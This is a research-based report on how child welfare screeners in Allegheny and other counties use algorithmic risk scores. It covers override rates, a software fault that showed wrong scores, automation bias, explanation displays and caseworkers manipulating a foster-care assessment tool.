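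The main objection is that a high risk of removal is not always a reason to investigate, because the family may need a different kind of help. Officials wrote in 2019 that supervisors often overrode the default for older children whose allegations didn't feel like abuse or neglect. The hospital data suggested that these children were in danger of serious injury, including self-harm, but the officials thought that support outside the child protection system might suit them better. In Statecraft's *How to Fix Risk Assessment in Child Welfare*, Alex Jutca, who leads the county's analytics team, gives a similar example of a teenager who may be heading for juvenile probation but is in no danger at home.

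Officials nonetheless considered a stronger default in 2019, because the existing ones had only slightly increased agreement with the model. Veale sees the frequent overrides more favorably, as a sign that staff were thinking critically, but accepts that an agency may discourage disagreement where the evidence behind a score is strong, if staff have the time and support to disagree. A count of overrides can't show whether supervisors are judging well, since they may override a sound score or defer to a bad one.

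Allegheny requires explicit approval to close a high-scoring referral but not to investigate a low-scoring one, much as Minnesota's old form let workers raise a family's risk level but not lower it. The rule is justified on the grounds that wrongly closing a referral can lead to a child's death, so a second person should check that decision when the score is high. But agencies already have stronger reasons to fear a missed case than a needless investigation, and the rule adds to that imbalance. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, some screeners told researchers that they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required.

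Screeners appear to override high and low scores at surprisingly similar rates. In Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's later period, they closed the referrals of 18 percent of high-risk children and investigated 19 percent of low-risk ones. The policy on open cases makes this comparison less reliable, because it increased investigations in both groups, but there is no sign that supervisors stopped closing high-risk referrals. A more practical drawback is that the county collects written reasons when staff override a high score but may not when they override a low one. Asking for a sentence of explanation in both cases would add little work, and the county could still reserve the supervisor's explicit approval for the decision that might leave a child in danger.

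## Can screeners tell when a score is wrong?

A software fault caused the AFST to display many incorrect scores during its first 17 months. De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault to study whether screeners follow incorrect scores, since deliberately showing them false ones would have been unethical. The three researchers did the study at Carnegie Mellon University, with funding from the Hillman Foundation and help from county staff. They neither built the tool nor campaigned against it, although one of them, Alexandra Chouldechova, had evaluated its fairness and published with one of its developers.

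### What the fault did to the scores

Some of the AFST's queries to county databases returned zero when the records contained a different value. Suppose the mother of the hungry seven-year-old in Pittsburgh had three earlier referrals, but the query returned zero. The model would score her as if she had never been reported, and the screen might display 13 when the correct score was 18. A few other scores were wrong because staff later updated a record, for example by naming a different person as the perpetrator.

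The researchers recalculated each score from the corrected records. They call the number displayed to the screener the "shown score" and the recalculated number the "assessed score", so the family in the example has a shown score of 13 and an assessed score of 18. The fault also affected the "mandatory screen-in" label. If the 18 came from the removal model, this family should have received the label but didn't, and the screener could close the referral without the special approval.

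The study excluded referrals without a score, referrals the county was legally required to investigate, and referrals about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 referrals, with 27,575 records for individual children.

The 2020 paper describes most of the errors as small. In a 2022 follow-up, De-Arteaga and colleagues give counts for 10,946 referrals from the same 17 months, and these show how common the errors were. The shown score was too low in 53 percent of referrals, too high in 24 percent and exactly right in only 22 percent. Even small errors could remove the label:

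| | Label displayed | Label not displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Referral merited the label | 891 | 1,958 |
| Referral did not merit the label | 41 | 8,056 |

The label was therefore missing from 69 percent of the referrals that merited it, while very few referrals carried it by mistake.

### What screeners did with the wrong scores

Researchers divide automation bias into two kinds of error. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a pilot misses a problem that the cockpit instruments didn't flag. An error of commission is acting on a mistaken warning. A hotline screener makes an error of omission by closing a referral because the displayed score is wrongly low, and an error of commission by sending a family for investigation because the score is wrongly high.

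De-Arteaga and colleagues first checked whether the tool had changed screeners' decisions. Screeners sent about 45 percent of referrals for investigation both before and after its launch, but they chose differently. After the launch, they screened in 71 percent of the referrals that merited the mandatory label, up from 58 percent.

Screeners seem to have made few errors of omission. Among referrals with a shown score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and about 30 percent of the rest. Investigators, who did not see the scores, opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in this range whose score was too low, and for 15 percent of the others. Screeners also sent about 30 percent of the referrals with the lowest shown scores for investigation, but only a small fraction of those with the lowest assessed scores.

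The results on errors of commission are less clear. Screeners investigated 66 percent of all referrals that displayed the label and 57 percent of those that displayed it by mistake. Below the highest scores, they treated families whose displayed scores were too high much like families whose displayed scores were correct. They apparently recognized some false alarms at the top of the scale but few elsewhere.

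The comparison of 66 with 57 percent also depends on very few referrals. The follow-up found only 41 wrongly labeled referrals, and if the 2020 sample had a similar number, the difference is about four referrals. With a group that small, chance could easily move the rate by 15 percentage points in either direction.

In a 2024 research review, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services concluded from the study that staff treat the AFST as a helpful source of information without relying on it too much. The evidence on underestimated scores supports at least part of that conclusion, since screeners did not just follow the score. It does not show whether they recognized that the score was wrong.

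### Correcting a score or ignoring it

A screener who never looked at the score would also do well on this test. The assessed score summarizes records that the screener can read in the Data Warehouse. A screener who used only those records and the call would tend to agree with the assessed score, and errors in the shown score would not affect their decisions.

Some evidence suggests that screeners relied mainly on their own view. The county's 2024 review describes a 2018 study by Chouldechova and colleagues, including one of the tool's developers. Screeners rated each referral for risk and for the severity of the threat to the child, both on a scale from 1 to 3. The product of the two ratings matched their decisions more closely than the AFST score did.

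Decisions changed when the tool was introduced, which suggests that screeners did not disregard it completely. The 2020 paper attributes the jump from 58 to 71 percent to the tool because the researchers knew of no other policy change at the time. But the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, in its 2019 evaluation summary, lists other changes that came with the tool. Screeners began to recommend a decision, whereas before they had mainly gathered information for their supervisors. The county also stopped requiring a preliminary home visit for every referral involving a child aged four to six. The follow-up found that screeners behaved similarly in 2015 and in early 2016, which makes a gradual trend unlikely but doesn't separate the effect of the score from that of the other changes made at its launch.

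Screeners also differed in how they responded to the tool. The follow-up examined seven who had each handled at least 500 referrals both before and after the launch. Three had already made decisions that closely matched the assessed scores, perhaps because they relied on the same records, and the tool did little to bring them closer. The other four moved toward the score. Experience may matter too, and *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) examines how it affects the match between hotline workers' decisions and risk scores.

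In the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, the software could display scores in morning screening meetings but, because of a technical limitation, not in afternoon ones. This allowed a cleaner test of whether workers use a score at all. Using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, they found that access to the score led teams to screen in somewhat fewer low-risk referrals. It had no such effect on higher-risk referrals, and the score's influence faded over time. Vaithianathan, as one of the AFST's developers, had no obvious reason to play down the effect. A score with so little influence can't mislead workers much when it is wrong or help them much when it is right. Allegheny's label, with its approval rule, may have influenced workers more.

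There is also little sign that screeners knew about the fault. The researchers suggest that workers might have detected it if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score, which implies that they did not. A screener could look at the seven-year-old's family, see three earlier referrals in the Data Warehouse, and decide to investigate without realizing that the 13 on the screen should have been an 18. That would be a good result for the child, but the fault would remain uncorrected and could affect other families' scores.

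Displaying the inputs might also have backfired, because a screener who saw "earlier referrals: 0" next to the score might have trusted it and not opened the Data Warehouse. The researchers thought screeners coped partly because they could still read the original records, and partly because many had learned the job before the tool existed. A newer screener who had always worked with a score might not have the same habits.

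The study also tests only one way for a score to be wrong. The fault produced scores that contradicted the county's own records, so a careful screener could correct for it by checking those records. A score can also be wrong when every input is correct, because the model's estimate of the family's risk is inaccurate. To recognize that kind of error, the screener would have to know something that isn't in the Data Warehouse.

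### When the label went missing

Among referrals that merited the mandatory label, screeners investigated about the same share regardless of the score displayed, even when the removal score shown was more than 12 points too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues infer that screeners used other information to identify high-risk families.

If that is the whole explanation, the label itself probably did little to cause the rise from 58 percent. Screeners investigated 71 percent of the referrals that qualified for the label but only 66 percent of those that displayed it. Nearly all the referrals that displayed the label also qualified for it, so screeners must have investigated families whose label was missing at least as often as those whose label was visible.

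The tool could still have contributed in other ways. Most families who lost the label were still shown with a fairly high score, and the follow-up reports that only 10 percent of scores were off by more than 5 points. A screener who saw a 16 instead of an 18 still had reason to be careful. De-Arteaga and colleagues also suggest that the tool may have led screeners to pay more attention to a family's history, whatever score it displayed.

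Another possibility is that the fault mostly affected families whom screeners would have investigated anyway. A query that wrongly returns zero changes nothing for a family with no records, so the errors fell on families with more on file. The researchers confirmed that the errors were not random by training two statistical models that could partly predict the size of a score's error from the facts of the case. If the families who lost the label were in more trouble than those who kept it, equal investigation rates could hide a real effect of the label, because screeners might have investigated even more of the first group had it kept the label.

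### The 2022 follow-up

The follow-up tries to deal with this problem by comparing similar referrals, using logistic regression to adjust for the assessed score, the month, the screener and the type of allegation. As a second measure of risk, it uses whether investigators offered services to the family or reopened an old case.

Compared with referrals that had the same assessed score displayed correctly, underestimated referrals had about 1.7 times the odds of investigation. Once investigated, they had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case. This confirms that screeners made few errors of omission, but the higher odds of investigation are odd if screeners were simply correcting the scores. In that case, they would have investigated these families about as often as families whose scores were the same but displayed correctly.

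The most likely explanation is that the assessed score was itself too low for many of these families, and that screeners learned from the call or the records that something was wrong. Screeners who disagreed with the assessed score were not necessarily mistaken, because it was only a prediction and in Version 1 could come from the re-referral model, which the county later dropped.

Later updates to the records may also explain part of the pattern, because the researchers calculated the assessed scores afterward, from records that staff could have changed in the meantime. Suppose an investigator discovered that the mother's new partner, who has a long record, was living in the home. Adding him would raise the assessed score above the one the screener saw, and the referral would look like an underestimate that the screener had caught. The researchers think such updates mattered much less than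 the faulty queries. However, neither they nor the county could reproduce the fault, so the two causes are hard to separate and nobody can rerun the test.

In this analysis, a missing label lowered the odds of investigation by about 20 percent when the other factors were held constant. The reduction didn't show in the raw rates because most families without the label also had underestimated scores, and screeners investigated families with underestimated scores more often. The label therefore seems to have influenced screeners somewhat, although other signs of danger usually outweighed its absence.

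The follow-up's conclusions about errors of commission are more cautious than the 2020 paper's. Referrals with overestimated scores had about 1.2 times the odds of investigation, with the largest effect on families whose assessed scores were low. Investigators were no less likely to find that these families needed services, so the extra investigations may have been justified. When a referral with an overestimated score also displayed the label by mistake, the odds of investigation were about 2.4 times those for a comparable referral with a correct score and no label, and those investigations led to services less often. With only 41 such referrals, neither result met the researchers' standard for statistical significance, but the researchers describe both results as a hint of automation bias.

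The two papers' findings are compatible. Screeners appear to have investigated wrongly labeled families less often than correctly labeled ones, but more often than they would have without a label. Needing a supervisor's approval made it harder to close a referral, whether or not the label was right.

An earlier study of judges found the opposite pattern. According to the follow-up, Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) examined Maryland sentencing recommendations that contained human calculation errors. Judges became more lenient toward violent offenders when the recommended sentence was mistakenly low, but tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. Allegheny's screeners were better at resisting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. The difference may reflect screeners' greater fear of missing a child in danger, which would make a low score less persuasive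 than a high one.

During the tool's first four months, newborns' risk scores appeared as 0. The county's evaluators left those months out. The follow-up includes them in its main analysis but also compares the three months before launch with the three months after the county fixed the problem. That comparison covered 3,850 referrals and gave similar results for screeners' decisions.

### How often supervisors override, and what happens next

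Estimates of how often staff closed a referral despite a high-risk label or default range from 18 to 39 percent:

| Period | Share closed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | About 25% of labeled referrals | Chouldechova and colleagues |
| August 2016 to December 2017 | 34% of labeled referrals | De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020 paper |
| August 2016 to December 2017 | About 23% of labeled referrals, by implication | De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022 follow-up |
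| December 2016 to November 2018 | 39% of labeled referrals | Allegheny County Department of Human Services |
| Version 1 | 21% of labeled children | Cheng and colleagues |
| October 2019 to March 2021 | 18% of high-risk children | Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince |

All but the last row concern the label in Version 1, so much of the variation comes from how each study chose and counted its cases. Families with open cases can't account for all of it, because the 2020 paper also left out families under investigation and still found a rate of 34 percent. A follow-up by the same researchers reports consistently higher investigation rates, which suggests that even modest differences in the sample matter. An agency would have to settle on one definition of an override before it could tell whether supervisors were departing from the default more or less often.

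Figures from Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also show what followed an override when the scores were working properly. In their later period, supervisors closed the referrals of 928 high-risk children. About 26 of those children (2.8 percent) entered foster care within 180 days, compared with 9.3 percent of the high-risk children whom the county investigated. Before the tool was introduced, the rates for children with equally high scores were 7.1 percent for those whose referrals were closed and 12.4 percent for those investigated. The relative gap between the two groups widened, as one would expect if supervisors had become better at choosing which high-risk referrals to close.

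But closing a referral itself makes removal less likely, because nobody visits the home and finds a reason to remove the child. New referrals are less affected by this problem, and they reflect less well on the supervisors' decisions. Within 180 days, 36 percent of the high-risk children whose referrals supervisors had closed were reported again, close to the 40 percent among those the county had investigated. Some of these reports may have been minor, but supervisors were clearly not picking out families who would avoid new referrals.

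Staff also overrode the tool in the other direction, investigating 339 low-risk children in the later period. Investigators opened a case for 16 percent of them, compared with 51 percent of the high-risk children they investigated. Most of these overrides therefore ended without services, though a worrying call can justify a visit even if the investigator finds nothing. About 9 of the 339 children entered foster care within 180 days, compared with about 4 of the 1,402 low-risk children whose referrals staff closed. An investigation makes removal more likely here too, but the difference is large enough to suggest that screeners had noticed danger in a few families the model ranked among the safest.

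## What do caseworkers know that the model does not, and what do they not know about the model?

A screener and a predictive risk model work from different evidence about the same family. When a teacher calls about a hungry seven-year-old, the screener can ask how long this has been going on and whether the mother has explained it. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) receives only a broad category for the allegation, such as neglect or caregiver substance abuse, and combines it with years of county records. A similar tool in Douglas County, Colorado, uses no information from the current call.

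The model can use more of a family's records than caseworkers have time to review. Douglas County's model draws on 460 predictors, while the teams that screen referrals there spend about three minutes on a family's history, according to Wildeman and his co-authors. A checklist only partly solves this problem because, as the Allegheny County Department of Human Services points out, a form short enough for workers to complete quickly may leave out relevant facts.

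### What screeners learn from the call

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County to see how staff use the score. The researchers, several of whom also worked on the study by Cheng and colleagues, did not build the tool and analyzed their results independently of the county. They asked workers to think aloud on the job. They watched screeners take 32 calls, 7 of which led to a recommendation using the AFST, and two supervisors make 14 decisions. With so few decisions, the study is better evidence of how workers reason than of how often they depart from the score.

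The researchers found that four things influence how much workers rely on a score: details of the case that the model lacks, workers' beliefs about how the tool works, pressure from the organization, and the difference between what the tool predicts and what they are trying to decide.

The details could indicate a higher or lower risk than the score did. In one case that a screener described, the score seemed high mainly because the referral listed the child's father. The screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and workers overrode the score. In another, the score was low, but the caller gave worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The model had no information about the visit, and workers sent the referral for investigation. Facts like these may help explain why, during the AFST's software fault, screeners so often investigated families whose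 scores were too low.

Screeners also consider why someone is calling. Separated parents may keep reporting each other, or a caller may misread another culture's way of raising children. Each of those calls then counts as an earlier referral and raises the family's score the next time someone calls.

None of this shows that the workers were right, because Kawakami and colleagues did not track what happened to the families. A parent in a custody fight has a motive to lie but also sees the child more than most callers do. A screener who dismisses the fifth call as retaliation may be correcting the model's mistake or ignoring repeated attempts to help a child.

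### Guessing at the inputs

Most of the workers had used the AFST for years but knew very little about how it worked. They remembered some training on how to run the tool, but few could recall being told which facts it used or how much each counted, and one screener asked the interviewer about this.

So they worked it out for themselves. Screeners read a family's history and bet on the score before running the tool. Some ran it twice, with and without a particular relative, to see how much that person's records mattered. Kawakami and colleagues compared the resulting beliefs with the developers' documentation:

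| What workers believed raises the score | What the model did |
|---|---|
| More earlier referrals | Raised the score |
| More contact with public systems | Raised it for juvenile probation and substance abuse, lowered it slightly for some mental health diagnoses, and ignored public benefits |
| More people on the referral | Raised it for parents, alleged perpetrators and alleged victims, but lowered it for more children |
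| Younger alleged victims | Raised the score |

Workers' guesses about the model were good, but their errors could affect decisions. One supervisor thought that receiving public assistance helped raise the score, although the model had stopped using those records in November 2018. A supervisor who believes this may discount a high score for a reason that no longer applies. A screener told the researchers that the allegation made no difference to the score, then saw the score rise after adding new allegations of neglect and substance abuse to an old truancy case. Another supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. Experiences like that led some workers to regard the tool as unreliable.

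Workers were also unsure how much freedom they had to disagree. They knew that the county's analysts held monthly meetings about overrides, and some said they occasionally followed a high score against their own judgment to avoid being accused of not using the tool. One screener said in an interview that the score had never changed a recommendation, but the researchers then watched the same screener switch from screening out to screening in after seeing a high score, explaining, "I have to recommend it." The researchers would have missed this influence if they had relied on the interview alone. The score was not high enough to trigger the default, so the screener had either misunderstood the rule or felt pressure to go beyond what it required.

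### Removal within two years or danger now

Even if a screener knew every input, the AFST would still predict removal within two years, while screeners mostly want to know whether the child is safe now and in the coming weeks.

Screeners can also see that removal is a weak stand-in for harm. One objected that the risk of removal "is inherently going to be increased by our involvement," since only the agency removes children. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a study of another child welfare agency, describes a similar gap between the outcome decision-makers care about and the stand-in a model predicts.

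The developers chose a two-year horizon so that screeners would consider long-term risk as well as the latest call. In 2018 a deputy director of the county's human services department attributed the staff's resistance to a lack of trust, which she or he expected would take time to build. Kawakami and colleagues found that trust was only part of the problem. Some workers thought it wrong in principle to base a screening decision on long-term risk. Others were willing to consider it, but nobody had explained how to combine a two-year forecast with a judgment about the immediate situation.

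The second group's complaint is the easier one to fix. When the law allows either decision and the call is borderline, a long history of trouble is a reasonable ground for investigating. All four supervisors and some of the screeners already used the score in roughly this way when they were undecided. A high score is a much weaker reason to investigate when the caller has described nothing that counts as abuse or neglect. Farley, Loper and colleagues interviewed 26 staff at two county agencies for *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies* (2023). The staff valued the tool for the extra information it gave, but similarly complained that its predictions often did not fit the content of the referral or the requirements of the law.

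The mismatch also complicates any claim that the model is more accurate than the screeners. Suppose a screener closes the referral about the seven-year-old, the mother dies 18 months later, and the child enters foster care. If decisions are judged by whether the child is removed within two years, this one counts as a mistake, though nobody could have foreseen the death and an investigation would not have prevented it. One Allegheny supervisor suggested counting only what happens within 90 days of the decision. That would be fairer to screeners, but it would leave out slow, chronic neglect, where a family's history should be most informative.

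### Forty-one meetings in Douglas County

Interviews depend on what workers remember and are willing to say. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Martin Eiermann, Wildeman and two colleagues obtained recordings of the discussions themselves. None of the four had helped develop the Douglas County tool, which the county built with the Centre for Social Data Analytics, where Vaithianathan works.

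In a trial, the county randomly gave some screening teams access to the score. It videotaped 52 meetings soon after introducing the tool, and the 41 usable recordings covered 207 referrals. Caseworkers had been told in a three-hour training that the score was based on past child welfare and public benefits records, did not take the current referral into account, and did not oblige them to do anything. They read the family's history and then the new report, discussed both, and reached a view before opening the score. The process took about 12 minutes per referral on average, with a range of 1 to 40.

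When the score matched the team's decision, the discussion ended. Caseworkers said that a low score "makes sense," and the researchers found no instance of anyone questioning a score that matched their own view. But the model does not use the content of the allegation, so a low score can't confirm that the allegation is minor. Caseworkers should have applied to matching scores some of the doubt they reserved for scores that contradicted their decision.

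Caseworkers treated scores in the middle of the range as useless. One team couldn't decide whether to investigate and opened the score, but the 8 they found didn't help. Another caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number." The screen also showed the share of children at each score whom courts later removed from home. That share was under 5 percent for scores below 9 and 35 percent for a score of 20. Caseworkers could have used those percentages to decide how much risk was too much, but they discussed only the score. Allegheny's staff had the same trouble with scores of about 10 to 14. The score is therefore less useful as a tiebreaker, because a family with a mixed record and an ambiguous allegation may well get a middling score.

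When the score contradicted them, caseworkers looked for what was wrong with it. They made three kinds of argument:

- **Too much history.** A score could be low because a family had no record, even if the new report described an injury, or high because of problems that the agency had already investigated. One team screened out a referral with a score of 19 on the second ground.
- **Too much weight on particular facts.** Caseworkers suspected that parental drinking inflated scores. They themselves gave it little weight unless it endangered the child, for example because a parent was driving drunk.
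- **No context.** The model could not tell that a social worker was already helping the family, or that the child was staying with a new stepparent rather than the parent with the record.

Caseworkers were right about much of this because they had learned in training that the model ignored the current referral. But they were also guessing, and expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score although the model had no such data. Even a true argument can fail to justify the decision. In another referral with a score of 19, involving suspected neglect, a caseworker reasoned that the child was not malnourished and did get soap, "even if it's small pieces," and the team screened it out. The model lacked these details, but they don't obviously make the family's history less worrying.

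The researchers found only two instances in which a score changed the outcome. In the first, a team had decided to screen out a report of physical abuse that lacked important information. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts, and the team reconsidered. In the second, a team had screened out a sexual abuse allegation because the child already had an open referral. A score of 20 made one member uncomfortable with that decision, so they alerted the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed combining the two. Both changes followed a high score and led to more scrutiny. The two instances should not be treated as a rate of 2 in 207, because only some of the teams could see a score.

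The researchers also tested whether teams were more likely to investigate referrals with higher scores, and found no significant relationship (a coefficient of −0.02 with a standard error of 0.04). They took this as confirmation that scores rarely made teams reconsider. But the estimate is imprecise, and a ten-point rise in the score could go with anything from about 60 percent lower to about 80 percent higher odds of investigation. And if there was no relationship, it can't be only because caseworkers ignored the score. Teams that never looked at a score would still have investigated high-scoring families more often if they had been looking for what the model predicts.

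Caseworkers showed no sign of resenting the tool or seeing it as a threat to their authority, but they had used it only briefly and knew researchers were recording them. The county has since updated the model and its procedures.

### Explanations, training and what workers made of them

Training did not ensure that caseworkers in Douglas County understood the model. Some admitted they hadn't read the materials, and others said they did not understand what the scores meant. The other common proposal is to explain each score on the screen.

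In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) designed such a display with 19 social workers and supervisors in Larimer County, Colorado. Vaithianathan, who was introducing the risk model there, is a co-author. In a practice session without explanations, teams tended to ignore scores they disagreed with, and one team said it didn't know enough about what the score meant to use it. The researchers then mocked up five kinds of explanation, and 13 screeners tested most of them on seven cases each. The cases combined real allegations with artificial family records.

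Screeners preferred a list of the facts that had raised or lowered the score. They called it helpful in 91.8 percent of their case analyses, compared with 16.4 percent for a screen that let them change a fact and see the new score. Nobody chose a ranking of the facts that most affected the model's scores in general.

Even the popular list could confuse people, because it compares each child with the average referred child. In a regression model, a fact's contribution is roughly its weight multiplied by the difference between the child's value and the average. Suppose each earlier referral has a weight of 0.1 and the average referred child has five. For a child with three, the contribution is 0.1 × (3 − 5) = −0.2, so the list shows three earlier referrals as a protective factor. The arithmetic is correct, but a screener may well see three referrals as a warning. One participant noticed that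 missing birth dates for two parents had lowered a score, and could not imagine why that would protect a child.

The study measured what screeners liked, not whether they made better decisions. The most common reason participants gave for trusting the model more was that the score agreed with their intuition. If people trust a tool because it agrees with them, an explanation may have little effect in the cases where the tool could correct them.

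Allegheny's staff wanted more say in how the score was calculated. For *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), the Carnegie Mellon team showed 12 workers up to ten ideas for a new display, on the same visits as its first study. All eight workers who considered the idea liked being able to remove a person or fact from the calculation, such as a dead relative or a jail term from ten years ago. Several themselves suggested, as a safeguard, that the supervisor see both the original and the adjusted score, or that the screener have to write down a reason. Workers also liked the idea of a warning that a case was unusual or its data incomplete. One recalled a child with serious behavioral health problems who had a low score because the treatment records were in another county.

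The study takes its title from a supervisor's reaction to a display of similar past cases. "It's not this case," the supervisor said, adding that a neighbor's family has no bearing on what is happening in yours. Larimer's screeners had objected to the same idea because they feared it would encourage bias and self-fulfilling prophecies, and the designers dropped it. In Allegheny, six of the nine workers asked thought it would be at least somewhat useful. The supervisor's objection is serious, but it would also apply to every risk score and to a screener's sense, after years on the hotline, that a certain kind of call usually turns out badly. Both are inferences from other families. A better version of the objection is that administrative records may contain too little detail to show which families are really alike.

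### Should workers see the inputs?

Allegheny publishes detailed documentation of the AFST online but deliberately tells its own staff little about the model. According to Kawakami and colleagues, the county feared that workers who knew which factors the model used would enter information selectively to get the score they wanted. The fear is reasonable, because workers did adjust their answers on older risk assessment forms.

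Withholding the list of factors behind a score may also keep the screener's judgment independent. A second opinion is useful only if it does not simply copy the first. A screener who sees "three earlier referrals, father on probation" beside a score of 18 may build the recommendation around those facts and give less thought to what the caller said. Without the list, the screener has to form a view from the call and the records, which makes a disagreement with the score informative. Experiments in other settings lend this some support. In the study of display ideas, Kawakami and colleagues cite research in which explanations led people to rely too heavily on a model, even when it made large errors they might otherwise have noticed.

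Hiding the model's inputs from workers has not worked well in Allegheny, though. Workers guessed at the inputs anyway and were sometimes wrong. One worker who believed the allegation type affected the score was reluctant "to go super crazy on allegations" when entering them, which is the behavior the county wanted to prevent. Hiding the inputs also does not make a screener's judgment independent if the screener has already seen the score.

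Agencies can better protect independent judgment by having staff form a view before they see the score. Douglas County's teams did this, so an explanation shown with the score could not have shaped their first opinion. Agencies could also separate general training from explanations of individual scores. Telling staff that the model uses the allegation's category but not the caller's account, and that it no longer uses public benefits data, would correct some of their mistakes about the model without suggesting what to think about any particular family.

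Independence also has a drawback in the Douglas County recordings, because caseworkers formed their own view first and then almost always kept it. An agency that wants the model's score to influence decisions needs a procedure for cases where the two disagree. It could ask the team to name the fact from the call that outweighs the family's history, and to check whether the model had already included that fact.

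## How does working with a score change caseworkers' judgment over time?

With practice, many caseworkers can guess the score before they see it, so asking them to form a view first no longer keeps their judgment independent of it. Long use of a score can also lead workers to defer to it, to adjust what they enter to get the result they want, or to stop paying attention to it once the novelty fades.

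These effects are hard to tell apart in an agency's data. A screener who recommends investigating a family with a score of 17 may be deferring to the score, or may have read the family's history, expected a 17 and decided before the score appeared.

### Screeners who never worked without the score

In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova of Carnegie Mellon University examined whether experience affects how closely Allegheny's screeners follow the AFST. They used 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019, excluding those in which staff had no discretion. They estimated how much each extra point on the displayed score raised the chance of an investigation, holding constant the allegations, the people involved, the month and the supervisor.

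| Group | Who belongs to it | Screeners | Share of referrals | Added chance of investigation per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | Handled at least 300 referrals before the AFST and 300 after | 11 | 41% | 0.8 percentage points |
| Junior | Started after the AFST and handled at least 300 | 16 | 34% | 1.1 percentage points |
| Temporary | Everyone else | 49 | 25% | 0.7 percentage points |

Moving from a score of 1 to a score of 20 therefore adds about 15 percentage points to the chance that a senior screener's referral leads to an investigation, and about 21 points for a junior screener's. This modest difference comes mainly from low-scoring referrals, which junior screeners were more likely than senior screeners to close. Senior screeners sent more families for investigation at almost every score, but the estimates imply a gap of about 10 points at a score of 1 and only 4 points at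 a score of 20.

Senior screeners may need the score less because they have learned to read a family's records for themselves. But the researchers compared groups of workers and did not follow anyone over time. New screeners might rely on whatever guidance the office offers, with or without an algorithm, and do so less after a few years.

The temporary staff complicate both explanations. If inexperience alone led to deference, they should have followed the score at least as closely as the junior screeners did, but they followed it significantly less closely and did not differ from the senior screeners. The researchers suggest that people who seldom use a tool or who trust their own judgment may rely on it less. Case assignment could also play a part, since supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced screeners, although the three groups' referrals had nearly identical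 average scores.

Cheng and Chouldechova measured agreement with the score, not the quality of decisions, so their results don't show which group was right about the low-scoring families. The results also give agencies a reason to watch staff turnover. As people who screened without the tool leave, an agency may follow its scores more closely even if no individual worker changes. The researchers recommend training that preserves what senior screeners know. When Kawakami and colleagues visited Allegheny, four of the nine screeners they interviewed had never done the job without the AFST. Three of the four supervisors had, and supervisors make the final decision, so the older habits had not disappeared.

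### Learning to guess the number

Eubanks (2018) spent a year reporting on the AFST for *Automating Inequality*, her critical book on how such tools treat poor people. Kawakami and colleagues later found that screeners could often predict the score, and they report that Eubanks had found the same.

Skill at guessing scores from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) may improve screeners' judgment or narrow it. Before the AFST, screeners rarely learned what happened to the families they screened. Guessing the score gives them quick feedback, but only about the model. A screener who correctly guesses a score of 18 learns something about which records affect the score, not whether the child is in danger.

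Knowing which factors the model uses is helpful if it prompts a screener to ask what the model has missed. It could be harmful if the screener interprets a caller's account differently because they expect a high score. In that case, even a recommendation that staff record before running the tool might not be independent of the model.

### Raising a child's score to keep a foster home

Workers who supply a tool's inputs and can predict its score can also steer that score. The AFST limits this by drawing mostly on existing records. In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) describe a tool that gives workers much more opportunity to do this. The researchers, who are critical of many child welfare algorithms, spent eight months at a Midwestern agency that serves about 1,300 children, where they observed 55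 meetings and interviewed 20 staff.

The tool is the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS). A caseworker rates a foster child's behavior over the past 30 days, first when the child enters care or moves to a new home and then every six months. CANS was designed to help staff communicate about a child's needs and plan services. The state also used it to set payments to foster parents, who received more for a child with greater mental health needs.

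Suppose the hungry seven-year-old enters foster care at this agency with nightmares and violent outbursts. The first assessment records serious needs, so the foster parents receive a high rate. Six months later, after regular therapy and patient care at home, the outbursts have stopped. An honest assessment would now cut the foster parents' pay because they helped the child improve. If they object, the caseworker can revise the assessment, scoring the child's behavior as worse than it is until the formula produces an acceptable rate.

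Caseworkers at the agency did this because they feared losing the placement. Good foster homes were scarce, and another move could harm the child. Caseworkers were also supposed to interview teachers and others who knew the child, but high caseloads left them little time, so they often spoke only to the foster parents, who had a financial reason to exaggerate. The agency also judged caseworkers each year partly on whether they submitted the assessments on time.

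Raising the score may well have been the best thing a caseworker could do for a particular child, but it also put false information into the child's mental health record, which others use to plan therapy and choose a suitable home. One supervisor said staff paid "little to no attention" to mental health needs when completing the form. Seventeen of the 20 people interviewed recognized CANS as the "rate-setting tool."

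Saxena and colleagues did not count how many assessments caseworkers altered, so their study helps explain the practice but doesn't show how common it is. Half of the interviewees said new caseworkers learned from colleagues and experience to manage the tool's conflicts by manipulating it. Experienced staff can therefore pass on workarounds as well as good judgment, which complicates the advice to preserve their knowledge.

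Staff at the same agency had less reason to manipulate a second tool, the Seven Essential Ingredients (7ei). Teams used it to rate a child's progress in areas such as relationships and the caregiver's capacity, and then discussed what to do next. No payment depended on the ratings, and managers refused to combine them into a single index because they thought staff were more likely to manipulate an assessment tied to one number.

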